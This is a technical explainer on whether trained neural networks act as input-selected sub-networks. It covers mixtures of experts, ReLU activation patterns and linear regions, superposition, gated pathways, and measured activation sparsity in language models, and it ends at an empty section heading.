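# Conditional computation in neural networks: does a trained network behave as a set of sub-networks selected by the input?

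## What it means for an input to select part of a network

In conditional computation, the input determines which parts of a neural network take part. Engineers build some networks with an explicit switch that sends each word or image through a few parts and skips the rest. Most networks have no such switch and run in full on every input, but researchers often find that much of the network has little effect on any one result. In both cases, a large trained network can be pictured as a bundle of smaller ones, with the input selecting among them. Whether this picture is right depends a good deal on what "take part" means.

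### Units, weights and the residual stream

The smallest working part of a neural network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function to produce its activation. Units that work side by side on the same numbers form a layer, and one layer's activations are the next layer's input. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the final output is useful. After that, only the activations change from input to input. Since the same weights are present for every input, the phrase "this input uses this weight" needs explaining.

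Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. As this vector passes through the network, every layer adds something to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers affect one another through what they add to it.

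Each block of a transformer makes two additions. With h for the residual stream, and leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them as

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can pick up information from the vector for "dog" ten words earlier. It consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own result to the stream. The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, applies the fixed function to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. A model often retrieves facts in this layer. The layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, and most of the debate about sub-networks concerns those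 units. The stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the contributions of all earlier parts.

An ordinary transformer is a dense network, meaning that it uses all its weights on every token. Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional computation in neural networks*, contrast this with ordinary software, where a program may contain millions of lines but execute only a handful at any moment. In the conditional designs they survey, the network can, depending on the input, drop tokens (such as those for the plain blue background of a photograph), skip entire layers, or run only parts of a layer. The last approach is the most directly relevant to sub-networks, and it predates the transformer by a quarter of a century.

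### From competing experts to cheaper computation

The original motive for selecting part of a network was to reduce interference between subtasks, not to save computation. When one network learns several subtasks, the weight changes for one make it worse at the others. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed a set of small "expert" networks and a gating network that assigns each case to one or a few of them, so that each case changes the weights of only the experts assigned to it.

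Getting the experts to divide the work took a change in the error function. Earlier systems compared the target with a blend of all the experts' outputs, and this tended to produce solutions in which many experts worked on every case, each patching up what the others had left over. Jacobs and colleagues instead made each expert answerable for the whole output:

E = Σ pᵢ ‖d − oᵢ‖²

Here d is the target, oᵢ the output of expert i, and pᵢ the gate's probability of choosing that expert. An expert that does better than the weighted average on a case gets more responsibility for it, and an expert that does worse gets less. (The simulations used a logarithmic relative of this formula, which performed better.)

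In this tiny experiment, the systems learned to tell four vowels apart from two acoustic measurements, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of 4 or 8 experts reached the error target after about 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for ordinary networks of similar size, and every system classified 90% of the test cases correctly. Different experts took over different pairs of easily confused vowels, so the input selected a sub-network fairly cleanly here, but from fewer experts than the designers had supplied. In all the simulations, all but two or three experts ended with a gate value of practically zero on every case.

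Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found on another vowel task that how the experts split the task also changed strongly with the information the gate received. Jordan and Jacobs (1991), in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, then nested the scheme, so that each choice splits a region of possible inputs into smaller regions, much as a decision tree does.

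*Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013) also discusses decision trees, focusing on how much computation they save. Bengio expected more capable systems to need far more parameters, and in most models the computation per prediction grows in proportion to the parameter count. In a decision tree it can grow as the logarithm of that count, because each branching rules out part of the tree. Bengio proposed a similar saving for deep networks, in which some units would multiply the outputs of others and would sometimes be exactly zero, so that the program could skip the units they multiply. Language models already had one layer like this, which stores a vector for each word in the vocabulary and uses only the vectors for the words in the input sentence.

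Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, tested conditional computation on a small scale, using images of handwritten digits. Each of 2,000 units in a layer had its own gate, and a training penalty kept each gate open about 10% of the time, so roughly 200 units were active for an average image. A gate that is either open or shut provides no usable gradient for training, and most of the paper compares ways around this. Test error ranged from 1.39% to 1.96% with the four kinds of gate studied, and from 1.60% to 1.92% in the comparison networks. The results suggested that a network's capacity could grow without a matching rise in computation, at least on an easy task, though the paper's appendix describes the saving as theoretical.

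### Three senses of "use"

The 1991 experts with a gate value near zero are an awkward case. The computer ran them on every vowel, and they made no difference. Did the input use them? The sentence "this input uses this weight" can mean three things:

- The weight is *executed*: the hardware performs the multiplication.
- The weight *contributes*: the product is not zero.
- The weight is *needed*: the output would change without it.

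A single unit can show how these differ. If it receives the numbers 4, 0 and 1 through the weights −1, 3 and 2, the sum is −4 + 0 + 2 = −2. Its fixed function replaces any negative sum with zero, so the unit outputs 0. A weight inside an expert that the gate has skipped provides a comparison.

| Weight | Product | Executed | Contributes | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | yes | yes | yes: without it the output is 2 |
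| 3 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | 2 | yes | yes | no: without it the sum is −4 and the output still 0 |
| any weight in a skipped expert | none | no | no | no |

The weight −1 matters for this input even though the unit is off, because it keeps the unit off, and deleting it would switch the unit on. The unit's output of zero adds nothing to the next layer, and Bengio pointed out that a program need not multiply it by the outgoing weights. Whether a program skips that multiplication is an engineering choice, so an outgoing weight can go from executed to not executed with no change in what the network computes.

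Removing almost any contributing weight from a large model changes the output slightly, so a researcher who calls a weight "needed" has to say whether a change in a decimal place is enough or the output word has to change. Removing weights one at a time can also mislead. If a sum has to exceed 2 and two weights each contribute 3, either weight can be removed, but not both. A list of individually dispensable weights therefore doesn't show which weights can be removed together.

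Much confusion comes from switching between these senses. Companies that state how many of a model's parameters are "active" per token are counting executed weights. Studies that count zeros among the activations measure contribution, while measuring need requires an experiment that removes part of the network.

### Three tests for a sub-network

A sub-network is a subset of a network's weights or units, considered as a smaller network. Any subset qualifies, so every network trivially contains sub-networks. Three tests help assess whether a trained network behaves as a set of sub-networks from which the input selects. *Sparse use* holds if only a small share of the network matters for a given input. *Recurrence* holds if related inputs use the same subset and unrelated inputs use a different one. *Separability* holds if a subset still performs its function when the rest of the network is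 removed, and if removing that subset leaves other behaviour intact. A network can meet each test to a greater or lesser degree.

Sparse use is the easiest property to measure, but it is the weakest evidence that a network consists of sub-networks. In the digit experiment, about 200 of 2,000 units are active for each image, and there are more than 10²⁸⁰ ways to choose 200 units from 2,000. If every image used a different choice, use would still be sparse at 10%, but the network would have no meaningful set of sub-networks. Bengio wanted something closer to this. His gates were not meant to be mutually exclusive but to form a distributed pattern, because a system that divides its inputs into separate regions, as a decision tree does, generalises poorly beyond each region. His proposal, which gave conditional computation its name, therefore resembles a short list of sub-networks less than the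 1991 design does.

Dropout is a training technique that shuts off a random half of the units at each step. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) classes it as "unconditional" computation because the paths do not depend on the data. Idle units alone therefore do not show that the input has selected part of the network.

Pruning, the permanent deletion of weights from a network, is at the other extreme. *Conditional Information Gain Trellis* (2024) distinguishes it from conditional computation because a pruned network is the same for every input. The same subset recurs every time, so recurrence alone cannot rule out pruning. The recurrence test therefore also requires unrelated inputs to use a different subset.

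Recurrence does not establish separability. A group of units might activate for every French sentence and still be useless without the units that handle grammar in all languages, or it might also do some arithmetic. Researchers often look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. In one common version, described by Barez and colleagues, a circuit counts as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a set of queries that exercise the behaviour. This tests whether the circuit can produce the behaviour, but a separate experiment is needed to find out what else fails when the circuit is removed.

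### When features share units

The pieces discussed so far, weights and units, are the ones the designers made, but the network's computation may not divide along the same lines. Interpretability researchers use the term "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a particular combination of increases and decreases across many units. Some units respond to a single feature and are called monosemantic, while many respond to several unrelated features and are called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

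The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting features share units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

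Five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers on each neighbour at about 0.31. A function that cuts off small and negative values can filter this out if few features are present at once. Deleting a dimension that lies along one feature removes that feature and collapses the other four onto a line, two on each side of zero. Removing one unit therefore damages the representation of all five features, even though any single input uses only one or two of them.

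This is a difficulty for the sub-network question, because a network could use its features sparsely without using its units sparsely. Elhage and colleagues suggest that practical networks are noisy simulations of larger, highly sparse ones. If so, the neat sub-networks would belong to the imagined larger network and have no separate set of weights in the actual one. They also say it is very unclear how much of their toy result carries over. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the feed-forward units that have added to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one, which certainly creates pressure toward superposition. But polysemantic units are not proof of superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the two as related but distinct, with superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic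 neurons.

To find features that share units, researchers train a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a dictionary much larger than the layer, then rebuilds the activations from those entries. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises active entries. The entries are often far easier to interpret than the raw units, but the penalty makes the description sparse whether or not the network computes in a sparse way, so sparsity alone is weak evidence that it does. Barez and colleagues also list instability as a failure mode, because a different random start can yield different features. A dictionary of activations also doesn't show which weights performed the computation, so some researchers have split the weights themselves into components.

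Ablation, the removal or neutralising of a part to see what changes, is the direct way to test need and separability. The researcher can set an activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, and the choice affects the result. If a unit's activation is normally near 5, setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never received in training, and the damage may come more from that unfamiliar value than from the loss of the unit. Ablation can also understate a part's importance. In the hydra effect, later parts of the network compensate for the missing part, so the output changes little even though the part contributed to it in the intact network.

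## How rectified units switch parts of a network on and off

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(z, 0), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called a bias. Its output is therefore zero whenever z is negative. Each unit acts as a switch that the input turns on or off, without a separate router or gating network. For any one setting of all the switches, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic, so ReLU networks are the clearest case of an ordinary dense network containing sub-networks that the input selects.

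### One linear map for each activation pattern

The output max(z, 0) is z multiplied by 1 when the unit is on and by 0 when it is off. In a network with one layer of these units, the multipliers form a diagonal matrix D(x), with a 1 for each unit that is on for input x and zeros everywhere else. If W₁ and b₁ are the weights and biases leading into the units, and W₂ and b₂ those leading out, then

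f(x) = W₂ D(x) (W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The diagonal of D(x) is the activation pattern. Two inputs with the same pattern have the same D, so the network applies the same linear map, W₂DW₁, to both and adds the same constant. (Mathematicians call a linear map plus a constant "affine", but much of this literature just says "linear".)

Here is a network with two inputs and three units:

h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

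h₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

h₃ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

y = h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃

For the input (2, 0), the three sums are 2, −2 and 1. Units 1 and 3 are on, so the pattern is 101 and the network computes (x₁ − x₂) + 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), or 3x₁ + x₂ − 2, which gives 4. For (0, 0.5), only the second sum is positive. The pattern is 010, the map is x₂ − x₁, and the output is 0.5. Altogether, four patterns cover the plane:

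| Pattern | Inputs that produce it | Map |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 |
| 100 | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₁ − x₂ |
| 011 | x₂ > x₁ and x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 |
| 010 | x₂ > x₁ and x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₂ − x₁ |

Three switches could make eight patterns, but units 1 and 2 are never on together, and they are off together only on the line x₁ = x₂. The maps agree wherever two regions meet, so the output never jumps when the pattern changes. For instance, 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 and x₁ − x₂ are equal on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, because unit 3 outputs zero where it switches on.

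A deeper network has one such matrix for each layer of rectified units. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, write the resulting map as a product of weight matrices in which the row of every switched-off unit is zero. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, multiply this product out into paths. A path runs from one input through one unit in each layer to the output, and it is active only if every unit along it is on. Without biases, the network's output is the sum, over all active paths, of the path's input times the weights along it. The small network above has six paths, four of them active for the input (2, 0).

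A network looks sparser when we count active paths instead of active units. Suppose a network has five layers of 100 units. If an input switches on half of each layer, only one path in 32 is active. If a second input also switches on 50 units per layer, including 40 that the first input switches on, the two inputs share 80% of their active units but only 33% of their active paths (0.8⁵). So whether the two sub-networks seem mostly shared or mostly separate depends on whether we count units or paths.

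### Do similar inputs get similar patterns?

The algebra holds for any weights, including random ones, so it can't show that related inputs use related parts of the network. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) were the first to test this directly, in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*. They trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 10,000 test digits, they recorded only which of the 1,000 units in the last hidden layer were on, not their activation values.

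A two-dimensional plot of the patterns, with similar patterns close together, showed ten clusters, one for each digit. The same layer of an untrained network showed no such structure, although its first layer showed some. The plot also showed some of the trained network's mistakes, such as 4s whose patterns lay among those of the 9s.

Srivastava and colleagues then classified each test digit by finding the training digits with the most similar on/off patterns. This nearest-neighbour method made 158 errors using only the patterns, compared with 161 for the network itself. The method did slightly worse than the network for two other types of unit, with 154 errors against 142 and 131 against 116.

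The patterns also settled early. In the first few passes through the training data, the average unit switched state between passes for up to 20% of the examples. After about three passes this fell below 5%, and it kept falling. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that training first assigns examples to sub-networks and then mostly tunes each sub-network on its assigned examples.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, classification from patterns had an error rate of 43.6%, compared with 34.5% for the full network. These networks used maxout units, which output the largest of several sums, so the pattern records which sum was largest instead of which units were above zero. Reducing the sums to ones and zeros accounts for only about two points of the nine-point gap, since nearest-neighbour classification on their full values already had an error rate of 41.4%.

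This is good evidence for a weak form of recurrence, in which inputs of the same class switch on similar sets of units. Some similarity is to be expected, because the last hidden layer feeds directly into the classification and has to carry information about the class in some form. The experiment provides no evidence about separability, because nobody removed a sub-network to see what would happen.

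### Untrained networks have patterns too

In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) measured how often images have identical, not just similar, patterns across the whole network. If n images produce m different patterns, their "redundancy ratio" is (n − m)/n, which is zero when every image has its own pattern. The ratio was close to zero for nearly every trained network they examined, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. If each pattern counts as a separate sub-network, the network uses a different one for almost every image.

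An untrained network also had a ratio of almost zero on MNIST. Random weights cut the space of possible images into pieces so small that hardly any two digits fall into the same piece. The fact that an image has its own pattern is therefore not evidence that it uses a meaningful sub-network.

Training changes how the patterns relate to one another. Simple classifiers did poorly on patterns from untrained networks, whereas nearest-neighbour classification on the patterns of five trained convolutional networks (a common design for images) was 98.6% to 99.5% accurate on MNIST. He and colleagues also looked at single layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the first layer, nearly every image had its own pattern, and the patterns predicted the class poorly. In later layers, more images shared a pattern, and the patterns predicted the class better.

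Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested more directly whether the learned switches matter. They used two networks of the same shape. The first determined which units were on for each input, and the second used those on/off states with its own randomly initialised weights. They froze the first network at different stages of its training and then trained only the second. With switches from early in training, the second network generalised worse than a comparison method based on an infinitely wide network, which does not learn switches. With switches from late in training, it beat that method and matched an ordinary ReLU network.

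This is the best answer to the objection about untrained networks, because the second network kept only the first one's switching, not its weights. Lakshminarayanan and Singh make the stronger claim that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is stored in the gates. That seems too strong for a general claim, since the experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10. The first network also has to run in full to set the switches, so the result does not provide a sub-network that works alone.

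### Counting the patterns

A network with N rectified units has 2ᴺ conceivable patterns, but many of them are impossible, like 110 in the worked example. For one hidden layer the exact count is a classical result in geometry. Each unit draws a flat boundary through the space of inputs, with the unit on at one side and off at the other. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the number of regions that m boundaries in general position create among n inputs:

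C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries from m. Three lines in a plane normally make 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. The worked example has only four because units 1 and 2 share a line. When m is much larger than n, the sum is roughly mⁿ/n!.

In deeper networks, a unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, which earlier theorists took as a reason why depth helps. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average network has far fewer regions than the maximum. For random weights, under mild conditions, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)ⁿ/n!, where T is a constant and N is the total number of units, however they are arranged in layers.

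Their experiments on MNIST counted regions in flat two-dimensional slices through the input space. For a network of N units, the count started near N²/2. With 60 units, that is about 1,800 regions, compared with 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible on/off patterns. The count fell slightly during training and then recovered. It stayed close to its starting level even when the networks were trained to memorise random data, where more regions would have helped. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar fall and rise in an upper bound on the number of regions around individual data points. According to *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023), gradient descent has difficulty creating regions because their total number is not a local property that it can directly optimise.

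The number of regions can still be very large. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and a network of 10,000 units, the formula gives about 10¹²⁰⁰ regions when the constant T is set to 1. This is a tiny fraction of the 10³⁰¹⁰ conceivable patterns, but it is far too many to list and vastly more than the number of examples in any training set. When a network has fewer units than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2ᴺ, the number of conceivable patterns, so it rules none out. A network could therefore be described as a short list of sub-networks only if many patterns were counted as one.

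### Neighbouring regions and the polytope view

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs with the same pattern of active units form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* treats each polytope as a linear sub-network and its pattern as a label for a pathway through the layers. Two polytopes that share a side normally differ in whether one unit is active, so they transform their inputs in almost the same way unless that unit has unusually large weights. The paper therefore proposes that a feature corresponds to a group of nearby polytopes.

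This view was partly a response to a problem with treating features as directions. Multiplying a layer's activations by a constant would not change the predicted class in a purely linear network, but in a real network it can switch later units on or off. For example, scaling up the activations for a picture of a cougar changed the prediction to "cheetah".

The evidence for the polytope view is mixed. Clusters of similar patterns in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, mostly had a single meaning, such as words for groups of patients in medical trials. The image classifier InceptionV1 had more boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class, while an untrained network showed no such difference. The difference in InceptionV1 was small, though it grew towards the output.

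A third prediction was that the predicted class would change where boundaries are densest, but this mostly failed when activations were scaled up. Some directions in GPT-2 Small also kept one meaning across many patterns, which weakens the case for interpreting each region separately. The paper leaves open whether the benefits of its description justify the added complexity.

Gamba and colleagues measured how much difference the boundaries make. They followed straight lines between images and recorded how far the network's output departed from a straight-line change between the two ends. In one experiment they trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels scrambled. The number of regions along the lines rose steadily with width, but the departure from a straight line rose at first and then fell, closely following the error on new images. The widest networks had the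 most regions but behaved more simply than medium-sized ones, because they computed nearly the same function in neighbouring regions.

The number of activation patterns greatly overstates the number of meaningfully different sub-networks. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures the average density of boundaries between linear regions around the data, instead of counting all the patterns, and connects this density mathematically to the number of dimensions that the network's internal representations occupy.

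### Grouping patterns into pathways

Another approach groups units that switch on and off together. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies gated deep linear networks, in which every unit is linear and separate gates turn groups of units and connections on or off. It starts from the identity behind the matrix D(x), max(0, wx) = step(wx)·wx, where step is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. The researcher then sets the value of the step for each example, instead of letting the weights determine it.

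This makes learning much easier to analyse, because each pathway learns like a linear network trained only on the examples for which its gates are on. Saxe and colleagues used exclusive-or (XOR), the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on, which no linear network can solve. A gated network with four pathways, one for each possible example, solves it, and its calculated learning curve closely follows that of an ordinary ReLU network with 128 units.

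The theory also predicts that pathways will overlap. A weight that lies on many pathways gets a training signal from all of them and learns faster. In one task, a network had to connect any of several input sources to any of several outputs. It could have used a separate hidden pathway for each combination, but shared pathways learned faster and came to dominate. If the initial weights were small, the network could handle untrained combinations once about 40% of all combinations were in the training data. With large initial weights, it learned the trained combinations without a shared representation and failed on new ones.

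Saxe and colleagues chose the gates by hand, so their results leave open which gates a ReLU network would learn. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question by looking for the gated network with the fewest pathways that is equivalent to a given ReLU network. An exact equivalent always exists, because one can copy the ReLU network's switches, but the copy explains nothing if it has as many patterns as the original.

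Their main task gave a network an object and one of three contexts and asked for the object's properties, some of which applied in every context and some in only one. An engineer might build one sub-network per context. The ReLU network did something else:

- One pathway was on in all three contexts and learned the average output.
- Three further pathways were each on in two of the three contexts and learned the corrections.
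- No unit was specific to a single context.

A gated network with one pathway per context learned more slowly than the ReLU network. Jarvis and colleagues prove that, for this task, only the overlapping arrangement matches the ReLU network's learning curve. The overlap increased as they added contexts. With C contexts, each correcting pathway was on in C − 1 of them. With five contexts, any one input therefore uses five of the six pathways, and removing one correcting pathway would disturb four contexts.

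This is a difficulty for the sub-network picture. The pathways are well defined and they recur, but their use isn't sparse and the contexts aren't separable. This result came from the speed of learning. The task didn't require it, since a gated network with one pathway per context can also represent the answer. However, the tasks are small and artificial, and nothing in the training encouraged specialised units. Jarvis and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is only informative when a few pathways are enough, and nobody knows whether that holds for a large language model.

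### Units that never switch fully off

Everything so far depends on units that output exactly zero. Many networks, including large language models, use smooth functions instead. One of these, GELU, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At z = −1 this multiplier is 0.16 and the output is −0.16. At z = −3 the output is about −0.004, still not zero.

The formula for f(x) still holds after this change if the diagonal of D(x) can contain any number between 0 and 1. But there is no longer a finite list of patterns, because two different inputs will almost never have exactly the same multipliers. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* describes the resulting regions as having curved or blurred edges. Transformers complicate this further because attention multiplies activations from different tokens together.

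*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a linear description is still possible for one input at a time. The method fixes selected parts of the calculation at the values they take for a particular text, then computes the linear map that remains. In two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, this map reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶.

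That answers the objection that smooth models have no input-specific linear map, but it gives weaker support to the sub-network claim. A ReLU network applies one map to a whole region of inputs, whereas this map is valid only for the text used to calculate it and doesn't have to be sparse. To say which parts of a smooth network are "off", a researcher has to choose a threshold below which an activation is small enough to ignore, and a language model's measured activation sparsity depends on that threshold.

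## How much of a dense language model is active on each token

The feed-forward layers of a language model hold most of its weights, and most measurements of inactivity concern their units. Activation sparsity is the share of those units whose output on a given token is zero or negligible. For rectified units, researchers measure it by counting zeros. For the smooth units of most current models, they instead set the smallest activations to zero and test how many they can remove before the model gets worse.

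### Exact zeros in rectified models

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) trained T5-Base, an early language model with 24 feed-forward layers of 3,072 rectified units each. Before training, about 50% of the units were active for any token, because random weights produce positive and negative sums about equally often. After training, the average was 2.7%, or roughly 83 units per layer, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. The share was almost the same on text outside the training set. They also trained a vision transformer, rebuilt with rectified units so that they could count zeros, and its share ended at 6.3%.

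Li and colleagues found that the set of active units changes with the token in the first layer of a pretrained T5-Base. Over about 410,000 tokens, a few units were on about half the time, 93.5% were on for fewer than one token in ten, and every unit was on at least occasionally. A low average alone would not show that the set changes, because the same few units could be on for every token and the rest for none, as in a pruned network.

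Deeper and wider models also had a smaller share of active units, although the number of active units rose with width.

A few recent large language models use a squared rectifier, max(z, 0)², which also outputs exact zeros. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured activations in Nemotron-H-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and 21,504 units in each feed-forward layer. On average, 92.73% of the activations were zero, leaving about 1,560 active units per layer. This average varied little between batches of text, and the lowest in 256 batches was 91.76%. In a smaller model with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

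The silent units do not contribute to the output, but the hardware normally computes them anyway. *BitSparse* saves memory during training by storing only the nonzero activations and their positions, which cuts the memory needed per token by about 30%, but it does not skip the multiplications. Skipping the weights would be harder because training processes many tokens at once and each token activates a different set of units.

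### Why training switches units off

Nothing in T5's training rewards sparsity, so Li and colleagues looked for a cause in the data. They first tested whether meaningful labels lead the vision transformer to organise images compactly. When they replaced every label with a random one, every layer still had fewer than 10% of its units on. Replacing the real images with random pixels gave the same result, so neither meaningful labels nor the simple structure of natural images can fully explain the sparsity.

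The remaining possibility was that large networks have capacity to spare once they have fitted their training data. Li and colleagues tested this by generating fresh random images and labels throughout training, so that no example was repeated and the model had nothing it could fit. Some middle layers became noticeably denser, with around 10% to 20% of units on, but this was still far below the 50% at the start of training.

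They suspect the training process itself, and have a short argument for it. Suppose the network's output is the sum of each unit's activation aⱼ times its outgoing weights vⱼ, and the error is half the squared distance from a target y. For a unit i that is on, the rate at which the error changes with its activation is

aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ) − vᵢ·y

where the sum runs over the other units. At the start of training the outgoing weights are random, centred on zero, and unrelated to one another or to the target. The second and third terms therefore average out to zero, while the first is always positive. Raising the activation of a working unit makes the error worse on average, so gradient descent pushes the activation down. Put less formally, a unit with random outgoing weights adds noise, and turning it down reduces the noise. Li and colleagues prove the same for cross-entropy, the error function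 that language models use.

The proof holds only at initialisation. After the first updates, the weights depend on the target and the last two terms no longer vanish. The proof therefore gives a reason for activity to start falling, but it doesn't explain why activity stays low through the end of training or why particular units remain on for particular inputs. The second question matters more for whether a trained network behaves as a set of sub-networks.

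### Gated layers need a threshold

Most current language models use a gated feed-forward layer:

FFN(x) = W_d (W_u x ⊙ σ(W_g x))

The matrix W_g and the smooth function σ produce one number per unit, called the gate. W_u produces a second number per unit, and ⊙ multiplies the two to give the unit's intermediate activation. W_d then turns these activations back into a vector the size of the residual stream. Many of the activations are close to zero, but hardly any are exactly zero.

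Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, propose a procedure that works for any such model without further training:

1. For one token, rank a layer's activations by size, ignoring their signs.
2. Keep the largest ones until their sizes add up to a fraction p of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero.
3. Do this for every token and layer, run the model on a set of tasks, and record its accuracy and the average share of activations set to zero.
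4. Lower p and repeat.

Suppose a layer has six activations, 5, −3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, whose sizes add up to 10. With p at 0.9, the first three are kept because they make up 90% of that total, and the other three are set to zero, for a sparsity of 50%. With p at 0.8, only the first two are kept, and sparsity is 67%. A model's *critical sparsity* is the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

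Szatkowski and colleagues measured this on nine standard tasks for three families of open models, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. These are some of the results for the intermediate activations:

| Model | Units per layer | Critical sparsity, base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 84% |
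| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11,008 | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 27,648 | 66% | 69% |

Larger models generally tolerate more deletion, although the trend is uneven in the Qwen family. Szatkowski and colleagues expect frontier models to be sparser still, but this is an extrapolation, since the largest model they compared has 32 billion parameters. They found a similar tolerance for deletion inside the individual experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that already runs only 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for each token.

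Gemma's 74% and Nemotron's 93% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Nemotron is the sparser model. The Nemotron figure counts units that contribute nothing. The Gemma figure comes from a removal experiment, so it is evidence about which units are necessary. Because the experiment removes all the small activations together, it doesn't assume that units that are dispensable one at a time are also dispensable as a group.

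The number still depends on which part of the network is cut and on the task. Cutting the gate instead of the intermediate activations lowers the number for Gemma 3 27B from 74% to 53%. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in a whole passage over repeated steps, could lose 83% of its intermediate activations on a test of physical common sense but only 51% on a test of pronoun resolution.

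Ranking by size also ignores the outgoing weights, so the procedure may keep a large activation that has little effect and drop a small one that has more. A better rule might therefore remove more activations, and Szatkowski and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound. But accuracy can understate the effect of removing activations, because most of the tasks are multiple choice and the model's probabilities can shift a good deal before its answer changes. When Szatkowski and colleagues cut activations in a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, its answers on a knowledge test tended to get longer, and some ran past the length limit.

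Skipping small activations saves little if the model must first compute them to find out which are small, because computing the intermediate activations takes over two-thirds of the layer's work. Some methods instead train a small network to predict which units a token will need. One of them, Deja Vu (2023), popularized the term *contextual sparsity*, which means that a small part of the network is enough for a given input and that this part changes with the input. Szatkowski and colleagues estimate that exploiting activation sparsity gives a real speedup of about 1.3 to 1.5 times. They also doubt that a predictor or threshold tuned on one set of texts will work on others, because critical sparsity varies so much by task.

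### How far activity can fall, and where it goes

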